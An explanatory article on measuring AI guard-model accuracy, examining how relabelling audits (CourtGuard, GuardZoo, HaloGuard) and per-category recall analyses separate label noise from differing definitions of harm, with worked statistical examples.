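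The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the audit. X-Guard is a multilingual guard model, the JailJudge model is a fine-tuned detector of successful jailbreaks, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard is an OpenAI model that reads a written policy with each request. The CourtGuard row reports the version with two rounds of debate, run on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

| Guard | All eight | ToxicChat | BeaverTails | HarmBench | WildGuard sample |
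|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 75.5 → 78.4 | 69 → 77 | 50 → 63 | 78 → 84 | 76 → 76 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 73.1 → 76.1 | 61 → 70 | 53 → 65 | 73 → 76 | 80 → 81 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 61.1 → 62.4 | 64 → 71 | 43 → 55 | 55 → 53 | 66 → 66 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 51.9 → 52.6 | 67 → 71 | 18 → 33 | 43 → 36 | 62 → 61 |
| ShieldGemma-27B | 57.6 → 59.6 | 57 → 65 | 53 → 65 | 48 → 48 | 60 → 60 |
| X-Guard | 56.8 → 57.3 | 62 → 64 | 72 → 76 | 50 → 50 | 52 → 52 |
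| JailJudge model | 83.2 → 87.3 | 64 → 79 | 67 → 79 | 83 → 89 | 85 → 87 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 81.1 → 85.3 | 66 → 78 | 57 → 71 | 82 → 87 | 88 → 89 |
| WildGuard | 84.0 → 87.9 | 66 → 77 | 80 → 89 | 84 → 90 | 87 → 88 |
| CourtGuard | 85.5 → 90.7 | 72 → 86 | 75 → 89 | 85 → 91 | 88 → 91 |

CourtGuard gained 14 points on both ToxicChat and BeaverTails, almost exactly the share of labels that changed. This follows from the design, because the auditors considered only changes that favoured CourtGuard. Its lead over WildGuard on all the items grew from 1.5 points to 2.8. Suleymanov and colleagues conclude that CourtGuard's advantage over older guard models becomes clearer once label noise is removed, but the way they chose the items could produce the same result.

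WildGuard's scores are more informative, because its verdicts did not guide the audit. Its drop from the WildGuard sample to ToxicChat shrank from 21 points to 11. Its 11-point gain on ToxicChat means its verdict matched the new label on 34 or 35 of the 39 changed items. In the formula d(2a − 1), d is 0.144 and a is about 0.88.

The 11 points still don't measure how much accuracy WildGuard loses because its definition of harm differs from ToxicChat's. The auditors used the MLCommons and OpenAI policies, which may conflict with WildGuard's guidelines. They also did not review items on which CourtGuard agreed with the ToxicChat label, and some of those labels may be wrong by the rubric too. Correcting them could raise or lower WildGuard's score.

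Part of the original 21-point fall comes from how the researchers scored WildGuard. They counted its verdict as unsafe if it classified the response as harmful, or if it classified the prompt as harmful and the response as compliant. ToxicChat's labels apply only to the user's query. When a user made a toxic request and the chatbot refused, WildGuard could classify both messages correctly and still be marked wrong. Using WildGuard's separate verdict on the prompt would have avoided this problem without re-annotation.

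### Why the auditors changed labels

ShieldGemma-9B's scores indicate which way the labels changed. This guard passed almost everything, so its score rises when labels change from unsafe to safe and falls when they change from safe to unsafe. Its 15-point gain on BeaverTails implies that nearly all 22 changes there were from unsafe to safe. It lost 7 points on HarmBench, so most changes there were from safe to unsafe.

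The examples fit this pattern. In HarmBench, the auditors found responses labelled safe that gave harmful instructions to users who claimed a professional reason for asking, such as a self-described researcher who asked how to synthesise fentanyl. In BeaverTails, they found harmless answers labelled unsafe, including an encyclopaedia-style description of foxglove.

Suleymanov and colleagues sometimes call the old labels noise and sometimes attribute the changes to different policies, and their examples include both. The foxglove label looks like noise, since it is hard to see how any guidelines would count a description of a garden plant as harmful. BeaverTails annotators also marked a balanced answer about whether a politician's voters belong to a cult as unsafe. They may have followed their guidelines correctly, because BeaverTails has a category for controversial politics.

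ToxicChat has a third kind of case, in which the record contains no chatbot response. The auditors marked these records safe because an empty response can't help anyone do harm. The original annotators had labelled the query, so both labels can be right. Other label changes involved jailbreak attempts that the chatbot refused, and sexual or harassing content near the borderline between the policies.

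The paper describes these causes but doesn't count how often each occurs. One of its explanations, that BeaverTails judges a request together with its answer, doesn't fit the scores. A rubric that counted the request itself would turn some safe labels into unsafe ones, yet nearly all the BeaverTails changes went from unsafe to safe. The other explanation, that BeaverTails has broader categories of harm, fits better. Having annotators relabel the same items under each dataset's own guidelines would show how many of the old labels were mistakes.

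If Llama Guard's training labels followed the MLCommons hazard list, the audit would come close to re-annotating the data under that model's source guidelines. The prompt that Suleymanov and colleagues gave Llama Guard 4 lists 14 categories, and at least 12 have a counterpart in the MLCommons policy they used. But categories with similar names can have different rules. The Llama Guard prompt forbids professional medical, legal or financial advice, while the MLCommons policy allows such advice if it comes with a clear disclaimer. The overlap also doesn't show which rules Llama Guard's training annotators followed.

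### GuardZoo: one set of labels for nine datasets

A larger project avoids the main flaw of the CourtGuard audit by relabelling every item. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines 32,460 items from nine datasets into a benchmark called GuardZoo. The largest sources are Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix, ToxicChat and BeaverTails, and three smaller ones cover AI agents that use tools or browse the web. The researchers merged the datasets' categories into 15 types of harm and discarded the original labels.

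Three language models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) first labelled each item independently. If all three agreed on whether an item was unsafe and on every category of harm, their label was final. This settled 20,133 items, or 62%, and human annotators decided the other 12,327. Because disagreement over categories alone could send an item to the annotators, the models disagreed about safe versus unsafe on fewer than 38% of items.

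Mo and colleagues then held out all 6,663 items from ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. They fine-tuned several guard models on 80% of the items from the other seven datasets and tested them on the remaining 20%. They then tested four of these models on the held-out items. The four had accuracies of 88% to 89% and F1 scores of 90 to 91 on the test items from the seven datasets, but accuracies of 81% to 85% and F1 scores of 37 to 66 on the held-out items.

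The same labelling scheme covers the training and test items, so different guidelines can't directly explain the fall. But prevalence can explain some of it. Mo and colleagues report that 50.6% of the whole benchmark is unsafe and give no separate figure for the held-out items. That figure can be narrowed down from the scores. If E is the share of verdicts that are wrong, the definition of F1 gives:

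True positives, as a share of all items = F1 × E / [2(1 − F1)]

The results of two guard models imply that between 15% and 24% of the held-out items are unsafe. ShieldGemma-9B has an error rate of 16.1% and an F1 of 65.6, so its true positives make up 15.4% of the items, and at least that many must be unsafe. Qwen3Guard-8B's true positives make up 5.4% of the items, and the unsafe items it missed can't exceed its total error rate of 18.6%, so at most 24% are unsafe.

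The next table assumes 20%, which implies about 58.5% among the items from the other seven datasets. Each cell gives the result on familiar datasets, then the result on held-out ones. The last column gives the F1 each model would have had on the held-out items if only prevalence had changed.

| Fine-tuned guard | Accuracy | F1 | Unsafe texts caught | Safe texts flagged | F1 if only prevalence changed |
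|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 88.2 → 84.8 | 90.5 → 66.1 | 96% → 74% | 22% → 13% | 67 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 88.6 → 83.9 | 90.9 → 65.6 | 97% → 77% | 24% → 14% | 67 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 89.2 → 83.1 | 91.4 → 46.4 | 98% → 37% | 23% → 5% | 67 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 89.0 → 81.5 | 91.3 → 36.9 | 98% → 27% | 24% → 5% | 67 |

For Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma-9B, the change in the prevalence of unsafe texts is enough to produce almost the entire fall in F1. Both models caught a smaller share of the unsafe texts but also raised fewer false alarms. The two Qwen3Guard models also show a loss that the change in prevalence does not explain. Across the possible range of prevalence, Qwen3Guard-8B caught only 23% to 35% of the unsafe texts in the held-out datasets.

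Most of this loss doesn't show up in accuracy because about four-fifths of the held-out texts are safe. If safe and unsafe texts count equally, Qwen3Guard-8B loses about 26 points and Qwen3Guard-4B about 22. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma-9B lose about 6 points each, but because prevalence is uncertain, the change could be anywhere from a small gain to a loss of about 10 points.

These losses fit the input effect, but they may have a cause other than the texts being hard to judge. Both Qwen3Guard models flagged fewer texts of either kind, so their decision threshold may have been too high for the new data. The models had also learned the Qwen Team's policy before Mo and colleagues fine-tuned them. They may have applied that earlier definition of harm to web pages and real chatbot queries, which differ from most of the fine-tuning data. If so, different definitions of harm could have contributed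 to the loss even though the labels followed one scheme.

On the familiar datasets, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 70.0% to 88.2% for Llama Guard 3, from 63.7% to 88.6% for ShieldGemma-9B and from 76.1% to 89.0% for Qwen3Guard-8B. The models learned a new definition of harm and saw new kinds of text at the same time, so the gains could come from either. The scores before fine-tuning also don't show whether different definitions of harm or harder inputs caused the lower accuracy.

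To calculate the definition effect, Mo and colleagues would need to score the same verdicts against the original ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation labels, which would take no new annotation. They report neither those scores nor the number of changed labels. If ToxicChat's items had the full dataset's toxic share of 7%, and the OpenAI Moderation texts had their usual unsafe share of 31%, about 13% of the held-out items were unsafe under the original labels. If 15% to 24% were unsafe after relabelling, more labels changed from safe to unsafe than the reverse, but these shares don't show how many changed in each direction.

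### Language models as annotators

GuardZoo would have cost far more if people had labelled all 32,460 items. But language models may apply a standard of harm that differs from the guidelines in the prompt. Mo and colleagues used models from three companies to reduce the influence of any one company's safety training. This helps when the models' labels differ, because people then decide. But if all three models are too strict about the same kind of text, they give it the same wrong label and no person reviews it. To measure how often this happens, people would have to label a random sample of the unanimous items without seeing the models' labels.

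Relabeling a dataset with a single model can change many of its labels. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) describes a guard model from the company FutureAGI, trained on private company data and public datasets that include ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. Gemini 2.5 Pro relabeled 48,218 texts, and the new label differed from the old one on 20.9% of them. It changed from "failed" to "passed" for 9,738 texts and from "passed" to "failed" for only 341.

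Avinash and colleagues attribute this to poor original labels, which they say often relied on keywords and ignored context. They checked samples of Gemini's proposed changes by hand, but a model with a more lenient standard of harm would also produce changes that go 97% in one direction. The team had also first mapped each dataset's labels onto four categories of its own, such as toxicity and data privacy, which could create further conflicts. The 20.9% therefore can't be read as a rate of label noise.

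The resulting bias depends on how much the annotating model's mistakes overlap with the guard's. In the audit of WildGuard's training data, GPT-4 and human annotators disagreed on 8% of prompts. If a language model made that many random mistakes on the 1,000-item example, A(T,s) would fall by almost 5 points and the definition effect would look too small. Shared mistakes can make the definition effect look too large. GPT-4 helped label WildGuard's training data, so using it to re-annotate ToxicChat could make WildGuard look more accurate than it is.

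Researchers can correct for this by having people label a random sample of the data. Suppose a language model labels 10,000 target texts and its labels give a definition effect of 10 points. On a random 500 of those texts, the model's labels give 9.5 points and human labels give 7.5. The model's labels overstate the effect by 2 points, so the corrected estimate is 8. If people and the model disagree on 8% of texts, the margin of error is about ±2.6 points, compared with ±3.2 from the 500 human labels alone. It would take about 770 human labels to reach ±2.6 without the model, so at this level of agreement the model reduces the human labeling needed by about a third.

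## What can be learned by reviewing only the model's errors?

In an error review, the researcher checks only the items on which the model and the dataset disagree, and decides whether each of the model's verdicts was right by the model's own guidelines. The researcher then counts those that were right as correct and recalculates the accuracy. In the 1,000-item example, the model's verdict matches the dataset's label on 720 items, so error review takes 280 judgements, while full re-annotation takes 1,000. Developers tend to read through their model's errors anyway.

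### The HaloGuard review

The technical report *HaloGuard 1.0* includes a large review of only the model's errors. HaloGuard is a guard model for prompts, with versions of 0.8 and 4 billion parameters (0.8B and 4B). Its developers wrote a detailed safety policy, which they call a constitution, and had language models generate training prompts from it. They tested HaloGuard on seven datasets, including ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, Aegis and WildGuardTest.

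The developers reviewed 1,420 failures from two consecutive rounds of English-language testing and compared each with the constitution. They judged that HaloGuard was right in 731 cases (51.5%), which the dataset had mislabeled. Another 648 (45.6%) were model errors, and 41 (2.9%) were too ambiguous to settle.

Mislabels made up 77% of the missed harms (prompts labelled harmful that HaloGuard passed) but only 3% of the false alarms. Together with the total of 731 mislabels, these shares imply that about 716 of about 930 missed harms and about 15 of about 490 false alarms were mislabels.

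The developers then corrected the labels they had judged wrong and left every other failure in place.

| | F1 | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 0.8B | 0.909 → 0.953 | 4.3% → 3.2% | 9.5% → 3.1% |
| HaloGuard 4B | 0.921 → 0.959 | 3.5% → 2.6% | 9.6% → 3.4% |

They conclude that most of HaloGuard's apparent misses are annotation errors, and that its false alarms are overwhelmingly real.

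### What counts as a mislabel

A "mislabel" here is a label that conflicts with HaloGuard's constitution. The review did not check any label against the dataset's own rules, so the 51.5% includes both label noise and differences in the definition of harm.

The published examples seem to include both label noise and different definitions of harm. One prompt labelled harmful is "Write a plan for world domination", which the reviewers called transparent hyperbole, so its label looks like noise. Another asks for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". The reviewers called it a linguistic exercise, but an annotator whose guidelines cover hateful language could reasonably have marked it harmful.

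HaloGuard's policy is narrower than some of the datasets' policies on this point. Under it, a prompt is unsafe if the user asks for help with real-world harm. The developers explain that a crude insult aimed at the chatbot is safe because it requests nothing harmful. ToxicChat's annotators were looking for toxic content, so they could correctly label the same insult toxic.

Some cases are debatable even under HaloGuard's own policy. The reviewers judged "Tell me a joke about men" to be safe. But the policy in Astroware's model card, *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*, lists bias and stereotyping as unsafe categories, so another reviewer might have called the prompt ambiguous.

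The developers attribute the gap between 77% and 3% to cautious annotators who mark borderline prompts as harmful. A policy narrower than the datasets' would produce the same gap. If HaloGuard's policy allows many prompts that the datasets treat as harmful, and the reverse is rare, almost all the disputed prompts will be labeled harmful. When HaloGuard follows its policy, it will pass these prompts, and each will count as a missed harm.

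*GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on another guard model, reports a different pattern. It finds that a notable portion of the model's false alarms have debatable labels, and infers that the true false-alarm rate is lower than the benchmark scores suggest. The direction of the supposed mislabels (harmful content labeled safe, or the reverse) may therefore depend as much on the policy of the model under review as on the annotators.

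A review that keeps the definition fixed gives some idea of how much label noise alone can contribute. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested an automated evaluator that decides whether a chatbot's response is a successful jailbreak. The evaluator disagreed with the first human label on 84 responses, and reviewers labelled all 84 again without seeing either judgment. They changed the label on 16 of the 74 apparent misses (22%) and 2 of the 10 apparent false alarms (20%). HaloGuard's 51.5% is more than twice as high, which fits the view that much of it comes from different definitions. However, the tasks and reviewing procedures differ too much to estimate that share by subtracting one rate from the other.

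### A share of errors is not a share of labels

The 51.5% applies only to the model's errors, not to the datasets as a whole. Wrong labels are more common among the errors because a good model will usually disagree with them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) describes the same effect in image recognition. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark assembled from pictures that models got wrong, and when people re-labelled it, they found that about 36% of its labels were wrong.

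The share of errors in which the model followed the source guidelines also rises as the model improves. In the 1,000-item example, these make up 110 of the 280 errors (39%), and the other 170 are wrong under both sets of guidelines. If better training reduced the 170 to 50, the share would rise to 69% even though no label had changed.

HaloGuard could be expected to make few genuine errors because its developers modelled the wording of their prompts on the training sets of WildGuardMix, Aegis and ToxicChat. They based the labels on the constitution, so HaloGuard's training covered the style of the test prompts but not the rules behind their labels. A guard model trained without such prompts would probably make more genuine errors, and mislabels would then be a smaller share of its failures.

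### Who reviewed the failures

The report does not name the reviewers or say how many there were, whether they were people or language models, whether they saw HaloGuard's verdict, or how often they agreed with each other. Language models judged and rewrote much of the training data, so they may have done some of the reviewing too. Astroware, which describes itself as a security start-up that builds guard models, judged its own product by its own policy. The judgements may still be right, but an outside team would need the reviewed prompts to check them.

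The published error rates also conflict. For the 4B model, the main scorecard gives 4.7% false alarms and 7.7% misses, while the corrected results start from 3.5% and 9.6%. For English, the cross-language comparison gives 2.4% and 2.3% in the text but 16.1% and 0.3% in the table. The first two pairs could come from one model at two decision thresholds, since the second has fewer false alarms and more misses. The model cards don't settle this. The card for the 0.8B model gives a threshold of 0.65 for its published scores, while the card for the larger model, Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-4B*, gives 0.50 for the same scores. The 4B card also notes that the conflict between 3.5% and 4.7% may be a reporting error, and lists the corrected 4B figures as not yet available.

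The correction is hard to reproduce. In one of the two rounds, the reviewers covered 74% of the missed harms. If 77% of those were mislabels, correcting them would remove 57% of all misses and lower the 0.8B model's miss rate to about 4.3%. Lowering it to 3.1% would require removing about 70% of the misses. The mislabel share may have differed between rounds, or averaging over datasets may have changed the result, but the report doesn't give the counts needed to check.

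### Why the corrected score can only rise

These figures would be biased even if the reviewers had made no mistakes. Reviewing only the errors can only raise the model's measured accuracy, because nobody checks the verdicts that were counted as correct. The 1,000-item example shows the size of this bias.

| | Error review | Full re-annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct under target labels | 720 | 720 |
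| Errors that become correct | +110 | +110 |
| Correct verdicts that become errors | not checked | −30 |
| Accuracy under source guidelines | 83% | 80% |

The 3-point difference comes from the 30 unchecked errors, and the review's results don't show how large it is. If 110 of the accepted verdicts had been wrong, the true accuracy would still be 72% and the definition effect would be zero, but the review would yield the same 83%.

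Medical researchers call this design discrepant resolution. They compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one, and use a third test to settle only the cases where the two disagree. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises against using this method to revise a test's performance figures. In its example of 220 people, the two tests disagree on nine, and the third test, assumed here to be the best available, agrees with the new test on eight of those nine.

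| | Compared with the older test | After settling the nine disagreements | Best test used on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new test | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| Share of cases missed | 9.1% | 2.2% | 13.7% |

The revised miss rate is far too low because both tests missed the condition in six people. The tests agreed on these people, so nobody retested them. Both tests also came back positive for one healthy person. The revised figures look much like HaloGuard's, whose miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, but the example doesn't show that HaloGuard's true rate is also higher than 3.1%.

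The FDA points out that settling disagreements by coin flip would also improve the apparent agreement. Coin flips would mark about 710 of HaloGuard's 1,420 failures as "mislabels", close to the 731 that the reviewers found. The reviewers were clearly responding to something in the prompts, because they marked 77% of the misses and 3% of the false alarms as mislabels, while coin flips would mark about 50% of each. But the rise in F1 is not in itself evidence that the reviewers were right.

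### Are HaloGuard's corrected figures conservative?

The developers call their corrected figures a conservative lower bound because they left ambiguous cases as failures and did not review every failure. Both choices do keep the corrected score down. But they also didn't review the verdicts scored as correct, which pushes the score up, and they don't mention this.

Either effect can be larger, so incomplete coverage does not guarantee a conservative estimate. Suppose reviewers in the 1,000-item example covered only 74% of the errors. They would find about 81 of the 110 cases, and the corrected accuracy would be 80.1%, almost exactly the true value. Reviewing the remaining errors would raise the estimate to 83%, further from the true value.

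A few label errors that this kind of review can't find could noticeably raise HaloGuard's corrected miss rate. The 0.8B model's precision, recall and false-alarm rate imply roughly two prompts labelled safe for every prompt labelled harmful. In a set of 2,000 prompts labelled safe and 1,000 labelled harmful, the model would miss 95 of the harmful ones. The corrected miss rate of 3.1% implies that about 66 of those would be relabelled safe and 29 would remain misses. The model would also pass about 1,914 of the prompts labelled safe. If only 1% of these were harmful under the constitution, there would be 19 more misses, and the miss rate would be 5.0%.

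The false-alarm rate has the same problem. The developers argue that the datasets systematically label harmless prompts as harmful. If so, HaloGuard has probably flagged some of those prompts too, and those flags were counted as correct. Suppose that 5% of the 905 prompts labeled harmful that it catches in this example are harmless under the constitution. That adds 45 false alarms to the existing 86 and brings the false-alarm rate to 6.2%, compared with the original 4.3% and the corrected 3.2%.

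These percentages are assumptions, and the true ones could be lower. HaloGuard's classifications may almost always match its constitution, in which case the corrected figures would be conservative. The claim that they are conservative depends on prompts that nobody reviewed.

### Reviewing some of the correct verdicts

The remedy is to add a random sample of the correct verdicts, weighted as in partial re-annotation. Let E be the share of verdicts that are errors under the target labels, and u the share of those errors that are right by the source guidelines. Let v be the share of the correct verdicts that are wrong by the source guidelines. Then:

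Definition effect = E × u − (1 − E) × v

In the example, E is 0.28, u is 110/280 and v is 30/720, so the effect is 0.11 − 0.03 = 0.08. Reviewing only the errors measures the first term but leaves out the second, which gives an estimate of 0.11.

A modest sample of the correct verdicts is enough to reveal a large bias. If the researcher reviews all 280 errors and 150 of the 720 correct verdicts, about six of the 150 should turn out wrong. The margin of error for the definition effect is then about ±3.1 points, compared with ±2.3 for annotating all 1,000 items. Mixing the sample with the errors also helps with blinding, because a reviewer who sees the dataset's label can work out the model's verdict if every item is known to be a disagreement.

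If a random sample of n items contains no wrong verdicts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, by a standard rule of thumb for 95% confidence. To support the claim about HaloGuard's miss rate, reviewers would need to sample the prompts labelled safe that the model passed. If they found no wrong verdicts in 300 of these prompts, the true rate could still be 1%, which in the calculation above is enough to raise the miss rate from 3.1% to 5.0%. Finding none in 3,000 would limit the increase to about 0.2 percentage points.

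The FDA considers such a sample of agreeing cases necessary for an unbiased estimate. It also requires the deciding test to be a reference standard, meaning the best available method. For guard models, the nearest equivalent is to have several annotators apply the source guidelines independently. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) say in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of such methods, that more research is needed on whether the modified designs adequately remove the bias. Reviewer mistakes are one reason for caution, because wrongly rejecting even 2% of the 720 correct verdicts lowers the estimated definition effect by about 1.4 points.

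A complete and accurate review of the errors gives an upper bound on the definition effect, because the second term of the formula can't be negative. In the example, the bound is 11 points and the total loss is 18, so at least 7 points must come from the inputs. The 110 cases also show that the two sets of guidelines disagree on at least 11% of the target items. For a partial review like HaloGuard's, the bound has to allow for the unexamined failures.

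The safest way to publish an error review is to report it separately from the model's score. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infections in joint fluid, researchers retested the samples on which the methods disagreed. They reported the results but did not use them to recalculate the test's performance.

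## What do error rates by harm category reveal?

Many datasets already label the kind of harm in each unsafe text, such as violence or harassment. A researcher can use these labels to find where a guard model loses accuracy without asking people to judge the texts again, which re-annotation and error review both require. The researcher maps the categories of the source and target datasets onto one list, then calculates the guard's recall in each category on both datasets.

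Comparing the two datasets' written guidelines helps explain why recall falls in some categories. If it falls only in categories that the training dataset's guidelines omit or define more narrowly, the guard is probably following the rules it learned, which suggests that the loss comes from different definitions. A fall in categories that both sets of guidelines define alike suggests harder inputs.

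This comparison covers only missed harms, because safe texts have no harm category. Some guard models return the violated category with each verdict, so a researcher can sort false alarms by that category. For example, many false alarms under intellectual property would suggest different definitions of harm if the target guidelines don't cover copyright.

### Matching the categories

Category lists from two datasets can match closely or poorly. *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets* (Jin, Wanner and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three cases. In the first, every target category also exists in the source dataset. In the second, several source categories correspond to one target category, as when posts against women and posts against LGBT people both count as "sexist". In the third, a target category has no counterpart in the source dataset, so a classifier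 trained on that dataset has seen no labelled examples of it.

Category names don't reliably show which categories match across datasets. *Addressing the Challenges of Cross-Lingual Hate Speech Detection* (2022) compares a German dataset, GermEval, with an English one from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. GermEval's "Abuse" category matched Stormfront's "Hate", so the researchers counted GermEval's insults and profanity as not hateful.

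As with HateXplain, researchers using AHSD have to decide whether offensive posts count as hate. Its tweets are labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023) counts only the hate speech class as hate, while *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) also includes offensive language. The 2026 paper warns that merging classes may inflate recall on datasets whose positive class was already broad.

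### Category mix and recall within categories

A guard model's overall recall can fall even if its recall in every category stays the same, because the target dataset may contain more of the harms the model tends to miss. Kitagawa's method for comparing death rates separates the effect of this change in mix from the effect of changes in recall within categories. Economists call it the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition.

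Suppose a guard model has these results on unsafe texts:

| | Share of source | Source recall | Share of target | Target recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 80% | 95% | 40% | 90% |
| Harassment | 20% | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| All unsafe texts | 100% | 88% | 100% | 54% |

Overall recall is the average of the category recalls, weighted by each category's share. On the source it is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88%, and on the target 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 30 = 54%. To split the 34-point fall, the researcher first changes the mix and keeps the source recalls, then changes the recalls and keeps the target mix:

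- Mix: (0.8 − 0.4) × 95 + (0.2 − 0.6) × 60 = 14 points
- Violence: 0.4 × (95 − 90) = 2 points
- Harassment: 0.6 × (60 − 30) = 18 points

More than half of the loss comes from lower recall on harassment. The researcher should therefore compare the two definitions of harassment first.

As with the four accuracies, the order matters. Changing the recalls first attributes 24 points of the loss to the mix, 4 to violence and 6 to harassment. Averaging the two orders gives 19, 3 and 12. Harassment's share of the loss can range from 18% to 53%, depending on the order.

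The split also depends on how fine the categories are. Suppose the guard catches 90% of severe harassment and 10% of mild insults in both datasets. If severe cases make up 62.5% of the source's harassment texts and 25% of the target's, recall on harassment falls from 60% to 30%, as in the table. With separate categories for severe and mild harassment, all 18 points would instead be attributed to the difference in category mix.

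The mix of harm categories can differ between datasets because the inputs differ or because the definitions of harm differ, so its effect can't all be attributed to inputs. For example, a target dataset may contain more harassment because it includes more hostile texts, or because its guidelines count more texts as harassment.

### Fourteen guard models on one list of harms

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) compared 14 guard models by harm category. They combined 79,331 texts from four datasets and sorted the harms into eight categories, which they defined themselves based on a framework from NIST, the US standards agency. They left out harms they considered outside safety, such as copyright violations and cybercrime.

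Most of the texts (67,521) come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text. Harsh and colleagues labelled these texts using Perspective, a toxicity scorer, and counted a text as unsafe if any of seven scores, such as profanity or threat, was above 0.5. Another 11,553 texts come from BeaverTails, and 257 come from HarmBench and StrongREJECT combined, which are two sets of harmful requests.

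The table gives recall in percent for four of the guards. Nemotron is NVIDIA's safety guard, EthicalEye is a small toxicity classifier, and gpt-oss-safeguard is the OpenAI model that reads a written policy. The second column gives the closest category in Llama Guard's hazard list, from Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*.

| Category | Closest hazard in Meta's list | Llama Guard 4 | Nemotron | EthicalEye | gpt-oss-safeguard |
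|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Self-Harm | 81.5 | 93.1 | 41.6 | 61.3 |
| Violence | Violent Crimes | 80.7 | 95.6 | 18.6 | 36.5 |
| Health misinformation | Specialized Advice, in part | 57.4 | 73.8 | 21.5 | 22.0 |
| Hate speech | Hate | 32.8 | 70.8 | 48.3 | 34.1 |
| Sexual content | Sexual Content | 29.7 | 83.0 | 77.5 | 26.8 |
| Threats | Violent Crimes, in part | 20.5 | 61.2 | 44.2 | 11.4 |
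| Harassment | Sexual harassment only | 18.6 | 75.9 | 89.5 | 22.9 |
| Profanity | None | 12.1 | 85.0 | 92.3 | 8.6 |

Llama Guard 4 missed about a fifth of the violent texts, but more than four-fifths of the harassment and seven-eighths of the profanity. Harsh and colleagues report that it missed 18.9% of "explicit" harms and 83.0% of "implicit" ones. They suggest that it relies on matching keywords, not on what the text means.

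They don't say which categories belong to each group, but the miss rates suggest a likely split: violence and self-harm average 18.9%, while harassment, profanity and threats average 82.9%. If this split is right, the "implicit" group includes profanity, which a keyword filter should catch more easily than any other harm listed. EthicalEye's results, with 92.3% recall on profanity and 18.6% on violence, look much more like keyword matching than Llama Guard 4's, which show the opposite pattern.

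### Llama Guard's hazard list

A simpler explanation is that Meta's list of harms has no category for profanity. Its 14 hazards include defamation, election misinformation and attacks on code interpreters, but harassment appears only as sexual harassment, under Sex Crimes. Meta says it trained Llama Guard 3 on these categories, and NVIDIA's page for Llama Guard 4 lists the same 14. A text that contains swear words and no other harm is safe by this list, so Llama Guard 4 is correct under the source guidelines when it passes such a text.

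Perspective's threat category only partly matches Meta's Violent Crimes category. Perspective defines a threat as any text that describes an intention to inflict pain, injury or violence (quoted in Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020, *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*). Meta's category covers content that enables, encourages or excuses violent crime. A line of fiction in which a character vows revenge could meet Perspective's definition without meeting Meta's.

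NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) lists 23 categories of harm, including Harassment, Threat and Profanity. Nemotron's recall is 15 points higher than Llama Guard 4's on violence, which both guards list, but 57 points higher on harassment and 73 points higher on profanity, which Llama Guard 4 doesn't list. Both guards classified the same texts, so the profanity texts can't be hard for guard models in general. We would expect this pattern if much of Llama Guard 4's loss in these categories came from its definition of harm.

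Hate speech and sexual content don't fit this explanation as well. Both guards' lists include them, yet Llama Guard 4 detected only 32.8% of the hate speech and 29.7% of the sexual content, 38 and 53 points less than Nemotron. Meta's definitions may be narrower than the benchmark's. Its sexual category covers nudity, erotic descriptions and explicit depictions of sex acts, so a crude joke might fall outside it. This is harder to argue for hate speech, because Meta's definition and Perspective's definition of an identity attack both concern hostility towards people because of who they are. Llama Guard 4 may be worse at recognising hate in this kind of text.

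MetaHateBERT also shows that a matching category name doesn't guarantee high recall. It was built to detect hate speech, but it found only 20.2% of the texts in the benchmark's hate-speech category. A failure to generalise across categories, which Harsh and colleagues blame for its low overall score, can't explain these misses. Either the benchmark labels hate speech differently from the training data, or its texts are too unlike the training texts.

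### Categories that come from different datasets

The differences between categories may also reflect differences between datasets. All 173 self-harm texts come from BeaverTails, while RealToxicityPrompts is the main source of profanity and threats. Llama Guard 4 does well on self-harm and badly on profanity, which could be due to the category, the style of the text or the labelling. Its recall was 63% on BeaverTails as a whole and 22% on RealToxicityPrompts, so the source matters. Recall for each category within each dataset would help separate these explanations, but Harsh and colleagues don't report it.

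Every safe text also comes from RealToxicityPrompts, so the benchmark has no harmless texts about self-harm from the same source as the harmful ones. A guard that flagged every mention of suicide would score 100% in that category, and the results wouldn't show that it also blocked requests for help. The category has few texts, so Llama Guard 4's 81.5% has a margin of error of about ±6 points.

The labels may also not match the text the guards received. The Perspective score for each RealToxicityPrompts item is the average of the scores for the prompt and its continuation, but Harsh and colleagues say they evaluated only prompts. If the guards received only the prompt, some may have been marked wrong for missing harm that was in the continuation.

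These results can't be used for a Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition because the published category counts add up to 78,380, while the benchmark has only 43,393 unsafe texts. Weighting Llama Guard 4's category recalls by those counts also gives an overall recall of 28%, compared with the 33% that Harsh and colleagues report. Some texts may belong to several categories, or the counts may include safe texts.

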